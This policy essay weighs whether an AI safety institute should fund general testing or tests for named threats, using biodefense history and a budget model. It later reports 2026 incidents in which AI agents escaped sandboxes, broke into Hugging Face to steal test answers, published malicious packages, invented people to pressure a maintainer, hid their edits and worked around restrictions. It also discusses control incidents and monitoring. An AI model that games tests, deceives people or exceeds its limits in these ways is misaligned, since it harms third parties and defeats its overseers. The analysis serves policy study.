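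The government was lucky that the outbreak involved a relative of smallpox, but it can make it more likely that work on one virus will help against another. NIH is supporting vaccines that would work against several poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and the virus behind the outbreak. It also studies selected viruses from the most worrying families, so that scientists will already know something useful when a related virus causes an outbreak.

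Ebola shows how narrow a single-agent product can be. American regulators have licensed vaccines and treatments for only one species of the virus, Zaire. In July 2026, during an outbreak of another species, Bundibugyo, ASPR was still planning to begin developing products against it. Ebola's place on the list of possible weapons had largely driven the investment in the Zaire products, but they were also useful in an earlier outbreak. In September 2025 the United States sent tests and an antibody treatment to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

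Even anthrax products have helped in natural cases, though very few people have benefited. In 2024 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a new laboratory method to identify a Louisiana patient's bacterial infection in hours instead of days. The patient recovered well after treatment that included antibodies from the stockpile. Officials also sent anthrax vaccine to people who may have been exposed while examining dead cattle in Wyoming in 2024 and Utah in 2026.

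Laboratories and their staff were useful in many more outbreaks. After 2001, many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and arranged to be available at all hours, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*. They began offering molecular typing, which helps investigators tell whether scattered infections come from the same source. The CDC also promoted networks for tracing food-borne disease. Laboratories in a national network that prepares for smallpox can now also test for mpox.

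State and local health departments, which receive preparedness grants from the CDC, did much of the work of responding to the recent H5N1 outbreak in cattle and poultry. Between April 2024 and March 2026, they and the CDC monitored more than 23,300 people exposed to infected animals. ASPR attributes responses like this to years of investment, but does not separate the contribution of bioterrorism money from that of other public health spending.

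Platforms need regular money too, because people leave and skills fade. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes the increase in laboratory spending after 2001 as brief. Federal money for emergency preparedness at New Jersey's hospitals fell from $11 million in 2010 to $5.5 million in 2018, according to Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Fed up-and-down budgeting after 9/11 undercut hospital preparedness*. The hospitals therefore had smaller emergency stocks and less training, and COVID-19 later overwhelmed them. Masks are useful against many germs, but this didn't help once officials had stopped replacing them.

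Platforms cannot yet replace products made for a named threat. After a smallpox attack, doctors would need vaccine at once. Kuiken and Gottron note that faster ways of making vaccines could reduce the quantities in storage, but that the stockpile will need its present products until those methods are proven. *Beyond the List* likewise recommends keeping the existing lists and adding general methods of detecting dangerous germs.

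### The 2006 law and the money since

Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006, the same year it reformed FEMA. The act was meant to improve the response to health emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural" (quoted in *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*). It led to the creation of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which supports the later stages of work on drugs, vaccines and tests. From 2010 to 2019, BARDA awarded $959 million for developing antibiotics, which are useful in ordinary hospitals as well as after an attack.

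By 2017, the federal health security budget as a whole was fairly broad. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated it at $12.9 billion. More than half was for work that applied to several threats, though this included efforts to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. About 20% was for nuclear and radiological threats, 13% for bioterrorism and 10% for pandemic flu and emerging diseases.

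By contrast, the stockpile's purchases in those years were mostly for anthrax and smallpox. The 2006 law had broadened the stated aim of health preparedness, but BioShield money was still tied to the list of material threats. Early in 2020, the administration's budget request for the following year included $535 million for BioShield and $306 million for pandemic influenza, according to ASPR's *Fiscal Year 2021 Budget-In-Brief*.

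COVID-19 changed the stockpile much more than the law had. By February 2022 it held 626 million N95 masks, about fifty times as many as before the pandemic. Official plans are also broader now. ASPR estimated in July 2026 that the main federal health agencies needed $66.9 billion for medical countermeasures over five years, about 65% of it for emerging diseases and tools that work against several threats.

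These figures are estimates of need, not money that Congress has provided. If funding stays at the level proposed for 2026, it will cover half of the total. BARDA, which is responsible for much of the work on flexible vaccines, treatments and tests, accounts for about $28 billion of the $33.5 billion gap. It also buys products for listed threats, so officials could spread the shortage across both kinds of work. The stockpile has to replace expiring anthrax and smallpox products on a budget that already falls short of its requirements.

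## How much protective work is shared across threats

Syringes stored for a bird flu pandemic were useful in a swine flu pandemic, and GAO judged that 30 of the Department of Homeland Security's 36 target capabilities applied to any kind of disaster. An AI safety institute has good reason to copy emergency planners if its work overlaps as much. A large general testing program is good value if it also protects people from hackers, weapon-makers and dangers nobody has named. But if each danger needs its own laboratory, data and experts, funding that program mostly takes money away from specialist work.

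### A model of the budget

A simple model shows how much depends on the overlap. Its numbers are an illustration, not estimates of real risks.

An institute has a budget of 100 units and faces three dangers. If it does nothing, cyberattacks will cause a loss of 60, biological attacks a loss of 30 and an unnamed danger a loss of 10. It can spend money directly on cyber or biology. It can't spend directly on the unnamed danger, because nobody knows what that is, but general work reduces all three losses. The loss that remains from danger *i* is

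Lᵢ · exp(−(xᵢ + s·g)/k)

where Lᵢ is the original loss, xᵢ is the money spent on that danger alone and g is the money spent on general work. The constant k sets how quickly returns diminish. With k = 20, the first 14 units spent on a danger roughly halve the loss from it, and the next 14 halve what is left. The overlap is s, the share of general work that helps against each danger. If s is 0.5, a unit of general work does as much against cyberattacks as half a unit spent on cyber alone, and does the same against the other two dangers at no extra cost.

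The institute should put each unit of money where it prevents the most loss. A small extra amount spent on cyber reduces the total loss by 1/k times the remaining cyber loss. The same amount spent on general work reduces the total loss by s/k times the combined remaining losses from all three dangers. The k cancels out, so the next unit should go to general work when s times the combined remaining losses exceeds the largest remaining loss from any one danger the institute can work on directly.

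Suppose s is 0.5. At the start, half the total loss is 50, which is less than the 60 from cyberattacks, so the first units go to work on cyberattacks. After about 8 units, the loss from cyberattacks has fallen to 40 and the total to 80, so the two options are equally good. The other 92 units should go to general work, which shrinks all three losses in proportion and so keeps the two options equal. The remaining loss is 8.0.

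| Overlap (s) | Best split (cyber / biology / general) | Loss with best split | Loss with named threats only | Loss with general work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57 / 43 / 0 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.4 | 22 / 8 / 70 | 12.3 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 92 | 8.0 | 17.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 5.0 |

With these losses, a mixture is best when s is between about 0.2 and 0.6. An institute that does only general work when s is actually 0.2 loses about 20 more units than it would with the best choice, compared with about 9 more for one that works only on named threats when s is 0.5.

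The lower limit of 0.2 depends heavily on the guess about how large a loss the unnamed danger would cause. If that loss is 20 instead of 10, about a quarter of the budget should go to general work even when s is 0.2. There is little evidence to check this guess against, so anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by changing the guess.

In the model, a procedure for adding new threats appears most valuable when s is low. Suppose the institute discovers what the unnamed danger is and can spend money on it directly. If s is 0.2, the lowest achievable loss falls from 17.0 to 14.8. If s is 0.5, it doesn't fall, because general work was already the best way to deal with that danger.

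### Two published models

Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, found a similar rule. Their defender can buy protection against terrorism, against natural disasters or against both at once, and stops buying joint protection when a unit of it costs more than a unit of each separate kind combined. In the simple model with only two named dangers, joint protection is likewise not worth buying when s is below 0.5. An unnamed danger lowers that limit because nobody can buy separate protection against it.

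*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) applied a more detailed model to Iowa, with 16 hazards and 52 projects from the state's emergency plan. Four projects helped against every hazard. The researchers assumed these general projects were half as effective at reducing damage as more targeted projects with the same official grade, which is close to an s of 0.5. With a budget of $600,000, the model selected four projects, two of them general. It selected a $24,000 flood project at every budget they tried.

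The general projects did well because only they could reduce losses from human disease. By the researchers' numbers, disease accounts for about $6.7 billion of the $7.6 billion in losses that Iowa can expect in a year without any projects. The figure of one half had little to do with the result. The example illustrates the budget rule well, but it is not evidence about the true value of s, because the researchers assumed the one half and did not measure it.

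### The overlap in AI testing

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI testing work is shared across threats. A single figure would be misleading anyway, because some parts of the work serve every team and others serve only one.

Computer infrastructure is the clearest case of shared work. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes what the British institute built over two years, in five layers:

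- **Evaluate:** software for writing, running and scoring tests
- **Isolate:** secure places to run code that nobody trusts yet
- **Connect:** a system that manages and records calls to AI companies' models
- **Run:** the machines, data and computing power that researchers use every day
- **Scale:** supercomputers that can host the largest open-weight models

A biology quiz and a simulated break-in could both use all five. Other groups with different interests have adopted the institute's testing software, Inspect. Apollo Research, which studies deception, dropped its own system for Inspect after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". Other governments use Inspect too, and METR has built its evaluation platform on it.

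Access agreements are also easy to share, and so are some staff, such as the engineers who connect models to software tools and the people who check test records for cheating.

Laboratory work is much harder to share. A cyber team could learn from the statistical methods of the 2025 trial with novice biologists, but it would have no use for its lab benches or cells. Secret data may be the hardest to share, because a weapons specialist may not be allowed to tell colleagues in the core why a task matters.

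Additional general work therefore probably becomes less useful as an institute does more of it. A second secure computer system adds little when the first already serves everyone, and a new institute can now get much of the software free. Suppose, then, that s is 0.5 for the first 30 units of general work and only 0.1 after that. The best split is 30 units for general work, 42 for cyber and 28 for biology, which leaves a loss of 11.7. This assumption is probably more realistic than any row of the table, and it supports a mixed mandate with a limited core of general work.

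Supporters of a general mandate could reply that research on how models behave keeps s high for much longer than software does, because each new model might sandbag in any team's tests. This is a strong reason to continue some of that research every year. But nobody has shown that ten more researchers on sandbagging would help the biology team as much as five more biologists would.

### A count of shared capabilities in a crisis

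The closest published estimate of overlap covers how governments would respond to an AI emergency, not how they test models. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each combining an action and a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. They wrote almost 30 scenarios about loss of control, extreme concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They then rated how useful each capability would be in each scenario, whether anything could replace it and whether a competent government could improvise it in time.

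In this pilot, nine of the 13 capabilities rated in the time available were useful in catastrophic scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power and biology alike. The other four concerned containment, meaning the power to cut off computing, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities.

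But a capability that is useful in nearly every scenario may rarely be decisive. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only scenarios where a capability could change the course of the crisis without placing an unacceptable burden on others, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability. A count of shared capabilities, like GAO's for disasters, can therefore make general work look more valuable than it is.

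At most two people rated each capability, and the team warns against relying on the rankings. The finding about coordination is still plausible, because any emergency needs somebody in charge. It is a better argument for giving one office clear responsibility before a crisis, which costs little, than for a large general research budget.

Their results also expose a weakness in the budget model, which assumes that more of one kind of work can always make up for less of another. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government that can detect an escaped AI system but has no legal power to shut down the computers it runs on may be little better off than one that can do neither.

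### What the rest of government spends

The right split for an institute also depends on what other agencies spend. Suppose they have already spent 40 units on cyber and 40 on biology, and the institute has 100 more to spend. Even if s is only 0.2, the institute should now put about 78 of its units into general work. The total loss is then 7.6, compared with 10.9 if it spends everything on the two named threats.

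Britain is moving toward this arrangement. Its plan of 24 October 2026 gave UK AISI £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, biosecurity £165 million and cyber defence £130 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a separate laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute up to £200 million in computing, access to models and technical help. The laboratory's purpose is to use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

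Because so much of the money for named threats is outside the institute, UK AISI has a better reason to concentrate on shared work than an institute that is its country's only defence. But most of that outside money is for protection, such as tracking pathogens and developing medicines, and very little of it is clearly for testing AI models. If UK AISI left biology tests to the new laboratory without a firm agreement, neither might end up running them.

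### Where the disaster analogy fails

Some governments already treat AI emergencies like other disasters. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A Chinese standards committee has also adopted a four-stage response system for AI, the same one the country uses for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. Sharing a system makes sense for tasks such as warning officials and deciding who is in charge, but the comparison with natural disasters is weaker for testing in at least three ways.

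Iowa had nine severe winter storms in 44 years, so Akbari and MacKenzie could estimate the chance of one at about 20% a year. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted pandemics or AI systems that escape control. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Such rules can exclude a new danger just because nobody can estimate its likelihood.

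The lack of base rates favours general work. If officials in the budget model know that one named danger would cause a loss of 60 and the other 30, but not which is which, they should treat each as an expected loss of 45. General work alone then becomes the best choice once s reaches 0.45, instead of 0.6. The same uncertainty means officials cannot show that the unnamed danger deserves any particular sum, so a budget office can reasonably ask for other evidence that the core is useful.

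Like AI misuse, terrorism has no reliable base rate and involves attackers who can adapt. The terrorist in the model by Hausken and colleagues chooses how hard to attack, whereas the weather doesn't respond to flood defences. A criminal who knows which dangers an institute tests for might look for one it doesn't, which is another argument for some general work.

FEMA's experience is a poor guide to how much of an AI safety institute's work is shared across threats, because FEMA moves supplies and helps people after a disaster, while an institute mainly produces information. The overlap GAO found was mostly in response and recovery. The prevention capabilities, such as detecting weapons and recognising threats, were specific to terrorism, and they are much closer to an institute's work than evacuation or search and rescue. GAO did count disease investigation, laboratory testing and risk analysis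 as common to all hazards, so measurement can be shared too. But GAO's figure of 30 out of 36 shared capabilities is probably too high for AI testing.

A test also reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil criticised President Biden's AI order for requiring tests without explaining what the government should do if a model failed one. The problem is worse for misalignment than for hacking, because agencies are already prepared to respond to hacking. In the pilot study, the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks. For now, this favours tests for named threats, because their results are more likely to lead to action. The larger gap is also a reason to prepare a response to loss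 of control, which would make general testing more valuable.

A single AI model can help with hacking and biology and also act against its user's instructions, so AI threats can be linked in a way that a hurricane and an anthrax attack are not. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three emergencies: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign state's theft of a powerful model, and the use of an openly released model to make a biological weapon. The first two involve the same model. In their takeover scenario, the AI system escapes by hacking and then designs a pathogen to weaken governments' ability to respond.

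This favours work that protects against several threats. Interviews with developers' staff, inspectors inside companies and a hotline for whistleblowers could each reveal any of the three dangers, and most of the paper's ten recommendations are similarly general. Protecting a model's weights better would help against theft and could also make it harder for the model to escape. Delaying a release to repair a safeguard may also reduce several risks.

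However, the same connections mean that work on a named threat can also reduce other risks. If hacking is how an AI system would escape, a good cyber team also reduces the risk of loss of control. The budget model understates the value of specialist teams because it counts money for cyber as helping only against cyberattacks. AI dangers are also more varied than those in public health, where, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review article notes, every threat is at least a biological agent. Tests for a pathogen and tests for an AI system that evades oversight may share little beyond the model being tested and the computers.

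Timing also makes it harder to share staff across threats. An emergency department can use the same people for a flood in spring and a chemical leak in autumn, because the two rarely happen together. But when a developer submits a new model, the biology, cyber and behaviour teams all need to test it in the same few weeks. They can share computers and an access agreement but can't easily lend each other staff. An institute that relies on a large pool of generalists could therefore run short of specialists whenever an important model arrives.

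## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about gaps in a threat list

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, a danger the American institute had already been told to look for. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company without being asked, a kind of danger that the institute's mission text doesn't list. US agencies now call such an event a *control incident*, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The months that followed are the best evidence so far on whether a government that tests for a short list of threats notices a danger outside it, and how it responds.

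| 2026 | AI developers and UK AISI | US government |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it | White House considers a review of new models; NIST holds a workshop on AI incidents (14 May) |
| June | OpenAI gets an early warning about its agents (27 June) | Trump signs the order on hacking tests (2 June) |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach (21 July); UK AISI detects an incident in its own tests (28 July); Anthropic discloses three incidents (30 July) | White House monitors the OpenAI case |
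| August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training (18 August) | White House finishes its framework for testing hacking ability |
| September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident (9 September); OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (from 20 September) | Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" (30 September) |
| October–November | Anthropic reports unintended actions on real websites (9 October) | CAISSI, the NSA and CISA publish guidance on control incidents (October); NIST reports on its May workshop (2 November) |

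### Mythos and the listed danger

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

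The announcement changed American policy quickly. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the administration, which had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety policies, was planning to vet new models before release. Officials were also drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models, although the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" two months earlier. The June order followed within weeks.

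A government with a threat list can therefore move fast when a listed danger gets worse. But the White House's plans all concerned what a person could do with such a model and how long defenders would need to prepare. Nobody there seems to have asked what a model with those skills might do when no attacker was involved.

### Break-ins without an attacker

According to OpenAI (2026), the Hugging Face breach began while GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Their test machines had no direct internet access, only a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine that was online, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises. To cheat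 on the test, they then broke into its production database and took the answers.

OpenAI had missed a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June, and that they traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The agents also reached other outside systems, including those of a Modal Labs customer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described a separate case the day before it disclosed the breach. In that case, it paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

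A week later, the British institute discovered that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. Agents took 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

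Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. A fourth, from January, came to light in August in records the search had missed. Anthropic explained in September that in all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.

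The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So the danger existed before the alarm about hacking, and Anthropic found it only by looking back.

### Operational failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly stated in their written reasoning that the internet they could see was a simulation. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that this was misalignment. Its researchers had restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and altered the evidence about whether its targets were real. Clearer signs that they were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence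 was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly treats the institute's own incident as a failure of alignment as well as of security. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This makes it harder to dismiss GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on the ground that Astra may have suspected a simulation.

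The label affects who has to fix the problem. If it is a security failure, engineers should isolate the test machines better, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. If it is misalignment, developers also have to change how they train models, and testers have to measure how models behave. Isolation is quicker and more certain, but it does little for an agent that needs the internet for ordinary work. A government body staffed only by hacking specialists would probably have accepted the explanation Anthropic gave in July.

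The behaviour is now also easier to measure. In Anthropic's simulated version of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply outside a simulation.

### The first official responses

American officials at first treated the Hugging Face breach as a hacking case. On 23 July, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring a "cybersecurity incident". OpenAI had used similar words. In early August the White House finished the framework that the June order had called for. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that this was weeks after agents had broken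 into real companies, and that the tests still focused on whether a model could carry out cyberattacks.

Officials had only 11 days between OpenAI's disclosure and their deadline, and the order had told them to measure hacking, which partly excuses them for leaving misalignment off their list. The review's focus on models close to release was a bigger weakness. OpenAI describes the more capable of the two models in the Hugging Face breach as a research prototype that it never intended to release, so the framework would have missed that model even if the list had included misalignment.

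OpenAI responded most drastically. Axios reported that on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The June order required neither pause. OpenAI had organised much of its safety work around named dangers, but within weeks it decided that this was not enough. In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", its own document on dangerous capabilities. It would now require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

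A Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management held a hearing on the matter. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The June order left unclear who is responsible when an agent breaks into a system without being told to, and the case could help settle that.

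### A definition that goes beyond hacking

In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA officially defined the new danger. Under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a control incident occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes an agent hijacked by a hacker. The operator's limits can be implicit, so logging in with other people's passwords, as the hypothetical model Heron does, would count if it were significant enough, even if no rule mentioned passwords. The agencies have put off defining a scale of severity.

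A footnote distinguishes a control incident, where an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face breach was both. But the agencies state that the two are "not coextensive", and some of their examples of control incidents don't require hacking, such as an agent moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders or making unauthorised payments.

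Anthropic had just reported some cases like this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a threshold for hacking ability would be very unlikely to flag it.

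The NSA's announcement of the guidance was narrower than the guidance itself. NSA (2026) gave three examples of the harm agents could do, all in cybersecurity: getting around network restrictions, moving sensitive data to places it should not go, and exploiting flaws to gain access. The announcement did not mention that the guidance's definition also covers machinery and payments.

NIST had started to think about such events before the breaches. Its invitation to a workshop on 14 May, reproduced in PACC's *NIST Workshop on AI Incident Management*, described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk". NIST's slides for the day, *AI Incident Management*, set out plans to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems, and to produce recommendations for incidents of misuse and malfunction, particularly those that harm national security or public safety.

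More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST published its report on 2 November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the report, describes the subject as attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The bulletin traces the work to a federal directive, the president's AI Action Plan of 2025, so the institute's list of dangers was not its only source of instructions. NIST's plans are firmest on cybersecurity, where it intends to update its existing guide to incident response. For AI developers, it is "exploring new resources".

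### Quick adaptation or late reaction

Supporters of a threat list can be fairly satisfied with this record. Within three months of OpenAI's disclosure, the agencies had published a definition that goes beyond hacking, without anyone having to rewrite the institute's mission text first. An agent that breaks out of a test acts much like an intruder, and security specialists already knew a great deal about detecting and containing intruders. Early in 2026, before the breaches, the institute had also asked for comments on the security of agents. In *Agent Security RFI*, a reply from the think tank CNAS, Egan and Withers called this focus "prescient".

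Critics can reply that the guidance is voluntary advice to companies and did not commit the institute to any new test. In November the mission text still named the same three dangers, and the June order still selected models for their hacking ability. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the administration to urge more rigorous tests of AI models, including tests for escape from sandboxes, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). Mehta had already argued in *Out of Bounds* (2026), a commentary for the think tank CSIS, that the Hugging Face breach exposed deep flaws in both AI regulation and companies' security.

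The May workshop shows that officials had noticed the danger before the July breaches, so the criticism that they reacted only after harm is too harsh. But they had not produced any guidance by then, and the breaches probably sped it up. Critics have a stronger case on testing, because American agencies have so far responded to the new danger with advice for companies, and any change in what they test for is not public.

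The government also had an unusually easy case, because the unlisted danger closely resembled a listed one. Agents had hacked companies, and the NSA and CISA had the skills and authority to respond to hacking. If the first serious control incident had involved an agent that emptied a bank account it was supposed to manage, or misused laboratory equipment, those agencies could have helped much less, and it's not clear which office would have taken the lead. The false police tip fits the new definition, but no agency has a stated duty to test for anything like it.

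### Britain's earlier research

UK AISI had studied unintended behaviour well before the July incident. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025) reported tests of three Claude models, one of them not yet released. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described tests for sabotage of safety research, which confirmed no instances. The institute later tested Mythos Preview for the same behaviour.

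Other AISI work was closer to what later went wrong. In March 2026 the institute published a test of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April it described an agent in a sandbox on its research platform that worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI's study of cheating, which included a model's attempt to get into the testing systems, came out on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions in the hacking challenge.

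Despite this research, UK AISI left internet access open in its hacking tests so that agents could download tools and the tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It closely controlled network access in all its other evaluations. The institute admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. The testers had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The cyber tests had in effect assumed that the models were aligned, even though the institute had a large programme on misalignment.

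Mistakes in the set-up explain part of the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed. Developers may have acted on the institute's earlier research in private, so its influence on their decisions is hard to judge. The findings should have been easiest to apply inside the institute, but it did not apply them to its cyber tests in time. Putting specialist teams and general researchers in one building was not enough, so a mixed mandate would need to require the specialists to respond to the general researchers' findings.

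The institute's breadth was more useful after the incident. Two months later it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations of a similar situation. Several of the researchers who investigated Mythos 5 had also worked on the institute's earlier studies of sabotage and propensity. Open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The paper reports nine out-of-bounds runs among the 43 with Mythos 5. The American agencies' main public response over the same months was their guidance for companies.

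### The missing comparison

No government has an institute with a fully general mandate and strong access to companies' systems, so nobody can check whether such an institute would have done better. UK AISI has much of that breadth, but it depends on companies for access. Australia's institute has a general mandate but is only about a year old. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test at OpenAI, which no institute had a right to watch.

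The most serious known cases also all happened in an unusual setting, hacking tests where testers had switched off safeguards and told the models to attack something. Companies then searched the records of such tests first, which could make control incidents look more like a cyber problem than they are. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records, many from outside cyber testing, and found nothing else as serious, so at least at Anthropic the pattern is not just a result of where people looked. This pattern may change as companies give agents more work involving money, machinery or other people's accounts.

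Anthropic's own alignment researchers are perhaps the closest stand-in for a general institute with full access. They could study their models during training and read the records of internal tests, and they had already seen milder forms of the same faults. But their pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. They had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the internet was real or simulated. Once they investigated, they took about six weeks to move from "operational failures" to a detailed account of misalignment. A general institute with similar access might well have reached that diagnosis sooner than a body that studies only hacking, but there is much less reason to think it would have prevented the incidents.
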